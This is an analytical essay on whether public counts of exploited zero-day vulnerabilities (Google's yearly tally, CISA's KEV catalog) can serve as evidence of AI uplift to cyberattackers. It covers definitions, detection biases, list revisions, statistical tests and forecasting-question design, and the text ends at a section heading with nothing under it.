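# Counts of exploited zero-days as evidence of AI uplift to cyberattackers

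## What the trackers count and what an uplift question asks

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do things on a computer that its owner never permitted. A few organisations keep public records of vulnerabilities that attackers have used in real attacks. Google publishes a yearly count, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains a catalog, and Mandiant, an incident-response firm that Google owns, publishes an annual report called M-Trends. AI systems can now find vulnerabilities and write working attacks on them, so it is natural to use these records to measure how much AI helps attackers and to resolve forecasting questions about it. Whether that works depends on what each entry represents and what a question about AI's help to attackers is meant to measure.

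### One flaw, from discovery to patch

WinRAR is a Windows program that packs files into archives and unpacks them. Until late July 2025 it had a path traversal flaw, which let an archive make the program write files into folders the user had not chosen. On 18 July researchers at the Slovak security company ESET noticed an odd file inside an archive and worked out that attackers were using the flaw. The attackers, a Russia-aligned group known as RomCom, were emailing archives disguised as job applications to financial, manufacturing, defence and logistics companies in Europe and Canada. Each archive seemed to hold one harmless file, but when the victim opened it, WinRAR also unpacked hidden files, including a shortcut that it placed in the folder of programs Windows starts at login.

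The flaw in WinRAR was the vulnerability. The malicious archive was an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Because RomCom sent the archive to real targets, security researchers would say that the flaw was "exploited in the wild".

ESET reported the flaw to WinRAR's developer on 24 July. The developer put a fix into a test version the same day and into a full release on 30 July. A patch is a fix that the software's maker distributes, and its date determines whether an attack exploited a zero-day. Google's counts come from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). Its report *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. The WinRAR flaw qualifies by either release date, because ESET saw attacks six days before the test version and twelve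 days before the full release. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public or already patched. Someone who used the same archive trick in September, against a company that had not updated, would have been exploiting an n-day, even if the flaw and the exploit were identical.

Lists of flaws also need shared names. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE ID (usually just "a CVE") as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. Under the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, the program authorises outside organisations to assign these identifiers. ESET, one of those organisations, reserved CVE-2025-8088 for the WinRAR flaw on 23 July and published the CVE Program record, *Path traversal vulnerability in WinRAR* (2025), on 8 August. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 12 August.

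So the WinRAR flaw became one entry, and it counts as one no matter how many groups exploit it or how many victims they have. A second group started exploiting it a few days after RomCom, but this didn't add to the count. An entry also doesn't mean that anyone was compromised. By ESET's data, RomCom got into none of the companies that ESET saw it target.

### Use, capability and harm

Uplift is what attackers achieve with AI beyond what they would have achieved without it. As a formula:

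uplift = (outcome with AI) − (outcome without AI)

The outcome can be any result of interest, such as break-ins, working exploits or money stolen. Once attackers have AI, researchers can observe only the outcome with it. They have to use a control group, a model or somebody's judgement to estimate what the same attackers would have done that year without it.

People who ask about AI and hacking often run together three questions that place very different demands on this missing number.

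One good case is enough to show that an attacker has used AI, so answering that question doesn't require a count of zero-days. There are many such cases. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and it includes only accounts with enough detail to study. But an attacker can use AI and get almost no uplift from it. For example, a gang that has a chatbot translate a phishing email gains very little if a translator would have done it for a few dollars.

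Forecasting questions can shift unnoticed from AI uplift to AI use. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before July 2026. Credible reporting that described the attack as "AI-enabled" or something similar was enough to meet the AI criterion. The question resolved No, with the crowd's last forecast for Yes at 4%. A Yes resolution would have shown that AI was used in a serious attack, but not whether the attack would have failed without it.

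The uplift question is whether AI made some class of attackers more capable. Answering it requires choosing which attackers and which task to study, and knowing how well those attackers would do without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) used a control group to measure this. The trial, which the research institute RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute, put 157 people through hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools and half without. On the easiest chain of attack steps, AI raised the completion rate of novices by 18 percentage points and that of technically trained participants by 5. The estimates for completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

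That result was soon outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent for programming work, running models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The exercises had no defenders, so neither result applies directly to a company with a security team. But they do allow a comparison with unaided people, which the traces of a real attack don't provide.

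Did total harm rise because of AI? This is the hardest of the three, because harm depends on much besides the skill of the attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the risk from one type of attack into four factors:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

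They first estimate each factor for a world with negligible use of AI, then ask human and simulated experts how AI would change it. The AI of the time raised the total in seven of their nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right because the estimates rely so heavily on expert guesses. The decomposition is still useful because its four factors don't include a count of exploited vulnerabilities. If AI doubled the number of criminals who can exploit the WinRAR flaw, the first factor would double, and so would expected harm, but the flaw would still be one entry.

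Much of the harm from cyberattacks also involves no new vulnerabilities. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon's study of data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases, using stolen credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. It adds that much of the exploitation involves known flaws. If AI mainly improved phishing, the zero-day count could stay flat even in a year when attacks did far more harm.

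Defenders have AI too, and their gains can cancel those of attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms, most of them software makers, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%. In a second comparison, with large firms outside China, the number exploited did not change. This is a rare case of real exploitation data with a comparison group, but the uplift it shows is to defenders, and the comparison is between a strong model and weaker ones, not between AI and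 none. Because the share fell steeply while the number did not change, a forecasting question about the share would have resolved differently from one about the number, even for the same vulnerabilities.

Nobody has convincingly shown whether AI has increased the harm from cyberattacks worldwide. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the International AI Safety Report 2026 states that it is difficult to confirm whether real-world incidents have increased because of AI.

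### What makes a good resolution source

People answer a forecasting question with a probability, and the outcome is later decided by the resolution source, a publication named in the question. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, recommend numerical data that a reliable public source publishes regularly. They also ask writers to make sure that the source will still exist when the question ends, and to say what happens if it does not. A good question should pass the "clairvoyance test" of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Someone who could see the future should be able to say, without further argument, whether the event happened.

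A source therefore has to be public, and its entries need dates. The type of date also matters. For the WinRAR flaw, the attacks and the patch came in July 2025, but the CVE record and the KEV listing came in August. Whether a question about "zero-days in July" includes this flaw depends on which date is used, and a careless writer might not specify one.

The source also has to be stable, meaning that the same events should produce the same count from one year to the next. The total number of new CVEs does not meet this requirement. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) finds that the year's publications are running 46% above a February forecast of roughly 43,757. Almost all of the excess arose because two organisations that assign CVEs, GitHub and VulnCheck, greatly expanded that work. The surge therefore doesn't show that software got worse or that AI was discovering more vulnerabilities.

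Finally, the source has to track what the question is about, which even a public, dated and stable source can fail to do. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls such questions misaligned, meaning that their wording is clear but doesn't match their intent. Gil's example is a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace. North Korea did, but the contract named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation, and the department declined to comment. The contract paid out as if there had been no launch, and people who had forecast the event correctly lost.

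An uplift question that rests on a count of exploited vulnerabilities runs the same risk. The clairvoyant could read off the number, but the way entries come to be counted gives reason to doubt that the number would be informative about uplift.

### From an exploit to an entry

Before a tracker lists a flaw, someone has to make an exploit for it, someone has to use the exploit on a real target, a defender has to detect the attack and identify the flaw, and the defender or the software's maker has to disclose the finding. The WinRAR flaw was listed within about four weeks of ESET's discovery, but the process can stop at any step and leave an exploit uncounted.

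An exploit may never be used, and if attackers do use it, defenders may not notice. Routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network mostly cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on their computers, so Charrier and colleagues think their count for such devices is probably too low. They also recorded very few attacks on web browsers in 2025. They say that browsers have become harder to attack and that attackers have become better at hiding, but they do not quantify either effect.

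Vendors can also patch a flaw without disclosing it. In March 2024 the network-equipment maker SonicWall silently patched a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on one of its appliances, and the flaw received no CVE. GTIG later found that an exploit it collected in late 2025 used the flaw. Even when a flaw is disclosed, the record-keeper has to be satisfied that it was exploited before the patch. Charrier and colleagues analysed image files that attacked Samsung phones through a flaw in Samsung's software, but they had not confirmed that anyone used the flaw before the patch, so they kept it separate from the zero-days.

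Put as a product:

recorded count = exploits used × share detected × share disclosed × share listed

"Exploits used" counts each exploited vulnerability once, and each share is a fraction of what remained after the previous step. Suppose attackers use 200 exploits in a year. For simplicity, assume also that defenders disclose everything they detect and the record-keeper lists everything they disclose, so the last two shares equal 1. If defenders detect 30% of the exploits, the record has 200 × 0.3 = 60 entries. If they detect 50%, it has 100, an increase of two thirds with no change in what the attackers did.

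Other combinations produce the same two totals:

| Exploits used | Share detected | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% | 60 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 |
| 300 | 20% | 60 |
| 500 | 20% | 100 |

A rise in the count from 60 to 100 is equally consistent with two explanations: attackers were no more active but defenders looked harder, or attackers became two and a half times as active but hid better. A count that stays at 60 could conceal a 50% increase in attacks. The count alone can't distinguish these possibilities without outside evidence on the share of attacks detected in each period.

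A change in the record reliably tracks a change in attacks only if the shares hold steady from year to year. That assumption is reasonable in a quiet decade but poor while AI is spreading, because AI also affects the shares. Defenders can use AI agents to read logs that no human would have had time for, which raises the share detected. Attackers can use AI to cover their tracks, which lowers it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay of June 2026, predicts that the most advanced attacks will become harder to detect for this reason.

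Even if every share were 1, the record would list every exploit that attackers used but would still give only the outcome with AI, which is the first term of the uplift formula. Calculating uplift also requires the second term, the outcome without AI.

### Why forecasters use the counts anyway

Each alternative to these counts is worse in some way. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, the clearest evidence of what attackers do with AI is in the logs of the companies that run the models, and those companies decide when to share what they find. The logs also don't cover attackers who run open models on their own machines. Victims and the firms they hire hold most of the forensic evidence, and most attacks never become public. Laboratory tests produce clear numbers about what a model can do, but they don't measure what anyone has done with it.

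CISA did not design its catalog as a measuring instrument either. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley explain in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000, What Does That Mean* that the agency launched it in November 2021 to help organisations decide what to fix first, because there were more new vulnerabilities than anyone could handle and attackers never exploit most of them. Forecasters use it anyway. When a Metaculus question asked how many flaws CISA would add to the catalog during July 2026, 131 people gave forecasts, with the most weight, about 31%, on 18 to 22 additions. The question is easy to write and settle, and few other figures about real attacks are published regularly.

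## Google's count of exploited zero-days

Google's public record of the zero-days that attackers have used goes back to 2014. It was started by Project Zero, a team of Google researchers who look for unknown flaws in widely used software. According to TechRadar's *Google flags several major zero-day security threats*, the team kept the record as an internal spreadsheet until making it public in May 2019. Google has since changed who compiles the count, what qualifies for it and which sources it draws on. The yearly total has moved because of these changes as well as because of what attackers did.

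### Project Zero's list

The team fills the spreadsheet from public sources. Google Project Zero's *0day "In the Wild"* counts a flaw only if neither the public nor the vendor knew about it when the attack was detected. This is stricter than GTIG's definition, which requires only that no patch was publicly available. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw to the vendor in June, attackers start exploiting it in August, and the vendor releases a patch in September. GTIG would count the flaw as a zero-day because no patch existed in August, but Project Zero would not, because the vendor already knew about it. The WinRAR flaw meets both definitions because ESET saw the attacks before it told the developer.

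When it introduced the list, Google Project Zero calculated that a new exploit was discovered every 17 days on average, or about 21 a year. It added that these discoveries often cluster, because attackers combine several flaws in one attack.

The early totals were fairly level. Stone (2020), a Project Zero researcher, gives 28 zero-days for 2015, 25 for 2016, 22 for 2017, 12 for 2018 and 20 for 2019. The figure for 2014 is 22, but Project Zero only began tracking that July, so it doubled its half-year count. Stone asked what was going undetected, and did not conclude that attackers had stopped improving, since defenders might have been improving at the same pace.

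### The jump of 2021

The list had 25 zero-days for 2020 and 58 for 2021, more than double the previous record. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) considered three explanations: less secure software, more use of zero-days by attackers, and better detection and disclosure by defenders. Stone thought better detection and disclosure explained most of the jump, but accepted that attackers had been investing more in zero-days for several years.

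The best evidence for this was a change in labelling. Apple began marking exploited flaws in its security notices in November 2020, and Google did the same for Android in January 2021. Twelve of the 58 zero-days were Apple or Android flaws reported anonymously. Anonymous reporters are unlikely to announce their discoveries, so without the labels the public would probably never have learned that attackers had used these flaws. Leaving them out reduces the 2021 total to 46, so the labels account for 12 of the 33 extra entries, a little over a third.

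The evidence on detection is weaker. The number of people and organisations credited with reporting a zero-day doubled from 10 to 20, and vendors found 17 zero-days in their own products, up from 5. Both increases could be explained by more people looking or by more attacks to find, and Stone called the number of reporters a very rough measure.

Stone also found little sign that attackers had become more skilled. About two thirds of the flaws involved memory corruption, a type of bug that attackers have relied on for decades, and only two of the 58 stood out as novel. This doesn't rule out more attackers using the old methods. Still, the count more than doubled in a year when the exploits looked much as they had before, which makes it harder to treat a rise in the count as evidence of uplift.

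### Two lists become one

Mandiant kept its own list, with the patch-based definition that GTIG now uses. It identified more than 200 zero-days exploited from 2012 to 2021, and saw the record total for 2021 as part of a long rise that it expected to continue. After Google bought the company, *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) merged Mandiant's list with that of Google's Threat Analysis Group, removed the duplicates, and warned that figures for past years would differ from those in earlier reports.

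*The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) put Google's count at 69 for 2021, up from 58, and 41 for 2022. The merged list had 106 for 2021 and 62 for 2022. Both totals rose by about half, but not because of new attacks, since both years were already over.

Later revisions have been smaller. Google's review of 2024 changed the counts for 2022 and 2023 by one each, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*. Charrier and colleagues revised the 2023 and 2024 counts in their review of 2025.

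| Year counted | April 2022 | July 2023 | March 2024 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 58 | 69 | 106 | – | 100 or fewer |
| 2022 | – | 41 | 62 | 63 | – |
| 2023 | – | – | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | – | 90 |

Each column is labeled with the publication date of a review. The last entry for 2021 is an inference. Charrier and colleagues call the 100 zero-days of 2023 a record and say that annual totals have stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, which rules out the merged list's count of 106 for 2021. They don't mention revising that count.

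GTIG's total for 2023 can still grow in 2026. GTIG assigns each zero-day to the year it was disclosed, and its 2025 figure has a cutoff date of 31 December 2025. But investigators may examine an old break-in years later and find that attackers used a flaw before it was patched. GTIG then counts the flaw, previously thought to be an n-day, as a zero-day in the year it was disclosed.

GTIG also depends heavily on other people's work. Its analysts combine their own research with Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and with public reports that they consider reliable but can't always confirm. According to *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024), Google's own teams discovered 29 of the 97 zero-days that year. The list includes the other 68 because people outside those teams found and reported them.

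Revisions of two or three affect a forecasting question only when its threshold is close to the count. A question on whether Google would count more than 75 zero-days for 2024 would have resolved No on the first review and Yes on the next. The merger caused a different problem. Forecasters asked in 2023 whether the count would exceed 80 would not have known that the answer depended on whether Google was about to combine two lists.

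The merged series also casts some doubt on disclosure as a full explanation of 2021. If new labels and better detection had caused the whole rise, the total should have stayed high in 2022, but it fell by around 40%. Part of the fall may have been unrelated to how active attackers were. Patches can take a long time to reach Android phones, and in the meantime an attacker can use a patched flaw (an n-day) almost as if it were a zero-day. Google's analysts thought this might be why they saw only three Android zero-days in 2022. In 2023, when Stone and colleagues saw fewer n-days used this way, there were nine.

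### What moves the number besides capability

Google counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, 12 more than its revised total for 2024. Mobile phones accounted for half of that increase. Their zero-days fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of this swing to how flaws come to be included in the count.

Phone makers build their systems in layers, so an attacker who uses one flaw to get into the browser needs a second to break out of the sandbox, the closed-off area in which the browser runs, and often a third to take control of the operating system. Together these flaws form an exploit chain, and GTIG counts each one separately. In 2023 researchers exposed four chains that attackers had used against iPhones. One had two flaws, two had three and one had four, so the four chains added 12 to the count. Several of the chains discovered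 in 2025 had three or more flaws, which Charrier and colleagues say inflated the number needed for a single objective. Better defences can therefore raise the count, because attackers may need one more flaw to get past each added layer of protection.

The count also depends on how much of a chain researchers recover. In 2023, Google's Threat Analysis Group caught an attack on a Windows computer that used a flaw in Chrome, but never recovered the rest of the chain, so the attack contributed only one known flaw. Charrier and colleagues say that researchers found more complete chains in 2025 than in the past. Five chains of three flaws each would add 5 entries to the count if researchers recovered one flaw from each chain, and 15 if they recovered all three. That difference of 10 is nearly as large as the increase in the count from 2024 to 2025.

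Other factors lower the count. Defenders have poor visibility into edge devices, where GTIG recorded 14 zero-days in 2025. Some of the most capable attackers concentrate on such targets, as just over half of the zero-days that GTIG attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances. Attackers' efforts to avoid discovery also lower the count. In its review of 2024, which Censys' *Google Data Shows Fewer Zero Days in 2024* quotes, GTIG attributed fewer zero-days to spyware vendors than the year before and said that the vendors' greater care to avoid discovery was likely part of the reason.

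Counts for particular groups of attackers are even less stable. GTIG attributed five zero-days to North Korean state groups in 2024 and none in 2025. For Chinese espionage groups the figures were 12 in 2023, 5 in 2024 and at least 10 in 2025, and for financially motivated criminals they were 10, 5 and 9. The North Korean figures do not show that the country lost the ability to use zero-days. According to SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises*, GTIG attributed only 42 of the 90 to any actor, and North Korean groups could have exploited several of the other 48. Chance may also have contributed. If each of five attributions were equally likely to fall in either of two years, all five would fall in the same year one time in 16, and anyone who checks many groups will find a few such swings. With numbers this small, it would be very hard to tell whether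 AI had helped a particular state.

### The figures of September 2026

Until 2026, the total varied widely but stayed within the same range. On 30 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, which covers January 2025 to August 2026. It reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Unlike the annual reviews, it counts exploited n-days as well as zero-days.

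GTIG recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) describes these as vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited during the period. By that description, the 141 would exclude a flaw disclosed before 2026 that attackers first exploited in 2026. The comparison would also slightly understate the increase, because flaws disclosed during an eight-month period have less time on average to be exploited within it than flaws disclosed during a twelve-month period.

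Zero-days averaged 11 a month, up from 8 in 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports 22 in August alone. That article and *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) both call the increase in the monthly average marginal, although it is more than a third.

An average of 8 a month is consistent with the annual review's count of 90, since 90 a year is 7.5 a month, which rounds to 8. GTIG may also have added a few zero-days to its 2025 total between March and September, as it has done with earlier years. Any total from 90 to 101 would round to 8 a month. The report's rounding is also loose. Press accounts give 10.5 a month for 127 a year, which is 10.6, and 18 a month for 141 in eight months, which is 17.6.

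Exploitation remained rare. Attackers exploited 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). This share is a poor measure of danger because monthly disclosures grew so fast, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Much of the year's unexpected growth came from two organisations that began assigning many more identifiers, as the half-year CVE forecast showed. If more identifiers go to obscure flaws that nobody attacks, the share can fall even when attackers are exploiting more vulnerabilities.

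### Did n-days drive the rise?

GTIG attributed the growth in exploitation to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working exploits, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". It suggested that attackers might be using AI to compare patched software with the old version, work out what the patch fixed, and write an exploit that works on unpatched systems. If that is right, a count of zero-days would miss most of AI's effect on exploitation.

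| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| N-days (the difference) | 2.5 | 7 | 4.5 |

N-days nearly tripled and accounted for more of the increase than zero-days did. But zero-days accounted for 3 of the extra 7.5, or about two fifths, which is a lot for something that GTIG plays down. The split is also uncertain because the averages are rounded. The 8 could be anything from 7.5 to just under 8.5, and the 11 anything from 10.5 to just under 11.5. Using the exact totals of 127 and 141 for all exploited vulnerabilities, the zero-day share of the increase could be anywhere from a little under 30% to a little over 55%. If 2025 had exactly 90 zero-days and 2026 averaged exactly 11, the increase was split evenly between zero-days and n-days.

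The counts support the other half of GTIG's statement, about high-risk flaws, much better. GTIG uses its own risk ratings, and a high rating means roughly that an exploit should work reliably, do serious damage and face no major obstacle. Markovic reports that exploited vulnerabilities with this rating went from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 99 exploited vulnerabilities with lower ratings in 2025 and 66 in 2026, which is 8.25 a month in both periods. If GTIG applied its ratings the same way in both years, the entire increase was in high-risk flaws.

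This has at least two possible explanations. Attackers may have become faster at exploiting dangerous flaws, with or without AI. They may also have had more dangerous flaws to choose from. Woollacott reports that disclosures of high-risk vulnerabilities rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, which GTIG attributed to a growing number of affected vendors and to disclosures being released in batches. If attackers exploit a fixed share of the high-risk flaws that become public, the count would rise with the number of disclosures even if attackers were no more skilled.

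AI might also explain the larger supply of vulnerabilities, because defenders use it to find them. GTIG found that half of the vulnerabilities that AI had probably discovered allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance, compared with 26% of other vulnerabilities. According to Mascellino, GTIG thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at critical infrastructure. Attackers have exploited at least one AI-discovered flaw, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, but GTIG called confirmed exploitation of such flaws an early indicator and not yet a trend. To explain the growth in n-days, GTIG said only that attackers were possibly finding AI useful for exploiting them, and a count of n-days can't show how an exploit was written.

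### Could the rise in zero-days be chance?

A count will vary from month to month even if the underlying rate doesn't change. The usual starting point for judging this variation is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a true average of 96 zero-days a year would give a standard deviation of √96, or about 10, and the count would fall between 86 and 106 in roughly two years out of three.

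To compare two periods, divide the difference between their monthly rates by the standard error of that difference:

z = (rate in 2026 − rate in 2025) ÷ √(pooled rate × (1/12 + 1/8))

On the rounded figures, there were 96 zero-days in 2025 (8 a month) and 88 in January to August 2026 (11 a month), so the pooled rate over all 20 months is 184 ÷ 20 = 9.2 a month. The standard error of the difference between the two monthly rates is √(9.2 × (1/12 + 1/8)) = 1.38, which gives z = 3 ÷ 1.38, or about 2.2. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

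August contributed a quarter of the 2026 total. Without it, there were 66 zero-days in seven months, or 9.4 a month. The same calculation, with 1/7 in place of 1/8, gives z of about 1.0, and chance would produce a difference that large about 30% of the time. A fair comparison would also drop the highest month of 2025, but this one shows how much of the apparent change depends on August.

Using the annual review's count of 90 zero-days for 2025 instead of 96 slightly improves the calculation, and gives a z of about 2.6 with August included and 1.4 without it. The figure for 2026 is still a rounded average. Across all the totals that would round to 8 and 11 a month, z with August included ranges from about 1.5 to 2.8, so the rounding alone could determine whether the result passes the conventional threshold of about 2.

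A bigger difficulty is that the count doesn't behave like a Poisson series. If zero-days arrived independently at the other seven months' average of 9.4 a month, a month with 22 or more, as August had, would occur about once in 3,000 months. Either the rate jumped in August or zero-days arrive in bunches. Bunching fits Google Project Zero's remark about clumping, since researchers who uncover one exploit chain may add three or four entries at once.

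The yearly totals give a rough idea of the extra variation. The latest published figures for 2022 to 2025 are 63, 100, 78 and 90. Their mean is about 83 and their variance about 254, so the variance is 3.1 times the mean, where a Poisson series would have a ratio of 1. This is about as much variation as there would be if every zero-day arrived in a group of three. To allow for it, one can multiply the standard error by √3.1, or about 1.75:

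| Zero-days in 2025 | Months of 2026 | z, Poisson | z, with extra variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 (8 a month) | January–August | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 96 (8 a month) | January–July | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 90 (annual review) | January–August | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 90 (annual review) | January–July | 1.4 | 0.8 |

None of the adjusted values reaches 2. Four years are too few to estimate the extra variation well. Some of that variation presumably came from real changes in what attackers did, but it makes sense to include those changes because an effect of AI would have to stand out from them.

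The rise in all exploited vulnerabilities is much harder to attribute to chance. The increase from 127 in twelve months to 141 in eight has a Poisson z of 4.2, or about 2.4 with the same allowance for extra variation. Any change in exploitation in the 2026 data is therefore clearer in the total that includes n-days than in the better-known count of zero-days.

A question on whether 2026 sets a record could easily resolve Yes when, even after a full year of data, the evidence for a lasting change in the rate of zero-days was still fairly weak. At 11 a month, 2026 would end with 132 zero-days, far above the record of 100. But with the extra variation included, the total would have to reach about 144 before its difference from 2025 alone gave a z of 2. Comparing 132 with all four earlier years gives stronger evidence of a change, since it would lie well outside their range. However, a standard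 test that allows for such a short baseline would still give a probability of about 7% that so large a gap would arise by chance.

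## CISA's catalog and its jump in autumn 2026

CISA's KEV catalog covers n-days as well as zero-days, and CISA updates it almost daily. Both features appeal to people who write forecasting questions, because Google's count leaves out n-days and appears once a year. From August to late November 2026, CISA added more than twice as many flaws to the catalog as in the same months of 2025. A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to establish whether attackers caused it and whether AI helped them.

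### How a flaw gets listed

CISA launched the catalog together with Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 22-01, which required US federal civilian agencies to fix every listed flaw by a deadline. Goldstein and colleagues give the deadline as 15 days for internet-facing systems and 25 days for the rest. In June 2026 CISA issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), which according to Executive Gov revokes two earlier directives. Under the new directive, the urgency of a fix depends on whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the attack would give. Private companies don't have to follow the catalog, but several security firms have built it into their products.

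CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three criteria for adding a flaw to the catalog. The flaw must have a CVE, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild, and a clear remedy, such as a patch. Failed attempts count as exploitation, as do attacks on a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable machines, security research, and publishing a working demonstration do not count.

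These criteria leave out some real attacks. The flaw that SonicWall silently patched in 2024 received no CVE, so CISA could not have listed it. Evidence of exploitation can also be hard to get. Goldstein and colleagues say that even a product's maker may not be tracking the first attacks, and that CISA's analysts often have to work from incomplete evidence. SecurityWeek reports that CISA says it updates the catalog within 24 hours of getting evidence of exploitation, but that evidence may arrive years after the attack.

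CISA's criteria for adding a flaw don't include its age. *US CERT Current Activity* (2026), published by CISA, reports that the agency added a Linux flaw with a 2022 identifier and an Android flaw with a 2025 identifier on 2 June 2026. In March, SecurityWeek reported that attackers had exploited a flaw in Rockwell's industrial equipment. The flaw had been public since 2021, but the exploitation had only just come to light. CISA also added iPhone flaws that month that are used by an exploit kit called Coruna, which targets 23 vulnerabilities in old versions of Apple's software.

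CISA also does not mark which entries were zero-days, so others have to classify them. Hive Pro's *CISA KEV February 2026* (2026) classifies 11 of that month's 28 additions as zero-days. CISA dates each entry by when it listed the flaw, so a year's additions are the flaws for which CISA first accepted evidence of exploitation that year, even if the attacks happened earlier.

### Additions by year and month

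0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* gives monthly figures from CISA's data, which add up to these yearly totals. The 2026 figure comes from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

| Year | Flaws added |
|---|---|
| 2021 (November and December) | 311 |
| 2022 | 555 |
| 2023 | 187 |
| 2024 | 186 |
| 2025 | 245 |
| 2026 (to 27 November) | 324 |

The first two totals are weak evidence about attackers' activity. CISA added 291 flaws in the month it launched the catalog and 226 more in March 2022, presumably because it was working through a backlog of flaws exploited earlier. The totals from 2023 on are more comparable. The 2026 total is the highest of those years, but a question on whether 2026 would set an all-time record is still on track to resolve No, because the 2022 total is higher.

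KBY Technologies counted the additions for the same part of each year:

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 14 | 17 | +3 |
| February | 27 | 28 | +1 |
| March | 32 | 26 | −6 |
| April | 15 | 31 | +16 |
| May | 24 | 21 | −3 |
| June | 20 | 23 | +3 |
| July | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| August | 15 | 31 | +16 |
| September | 16 | 43 | +27 |
| October | 31 | 36 | +5 |
| November (to the 27th) | 10 | 42 | +32 |
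| Total | 224 | 324 | +100 |

CISA added 172 vulnerabilities to its catalog through July 2026, close to the 152 it added in the same months of 2025. From August to 27 November, it added 152 in 2026 and 72 in 2025. August's 31 additions only matched April's, but September, October and November each had more than any month since June 2022. July's 26 additions were also somewhat above expectations, as Metaculus forecasters had put most weight on 18 to 22.

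The test applied earlier to Google's zero-days works here too. For two periods of equal length it reduces to the difference between the counts divided by the square root of their sum. For August to 27 November:

z = (152 − 72) ÷ √(152 + 72) = 5.3

Catalog entries also arrive in bunches (CISA added ten on 25 November alone), so this overstates the evidence. From 2023 to 2025, the variance of the monthly additions was about 2.2 times their mean, and allowing for that reduces z to 3.6. That figure is still too high, because August was chosen as the starting point only after the jump was visible. Comparing both full periods, 324 with 224, avoids that problem and gives a z of 2.9 with the same allowance. For January to July alone, z is 0.7. So the catalog is better evidence of a change than Google's zero-days were, and nearly all of that evidence comes from the autumn.

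### Which flaws made up the rise

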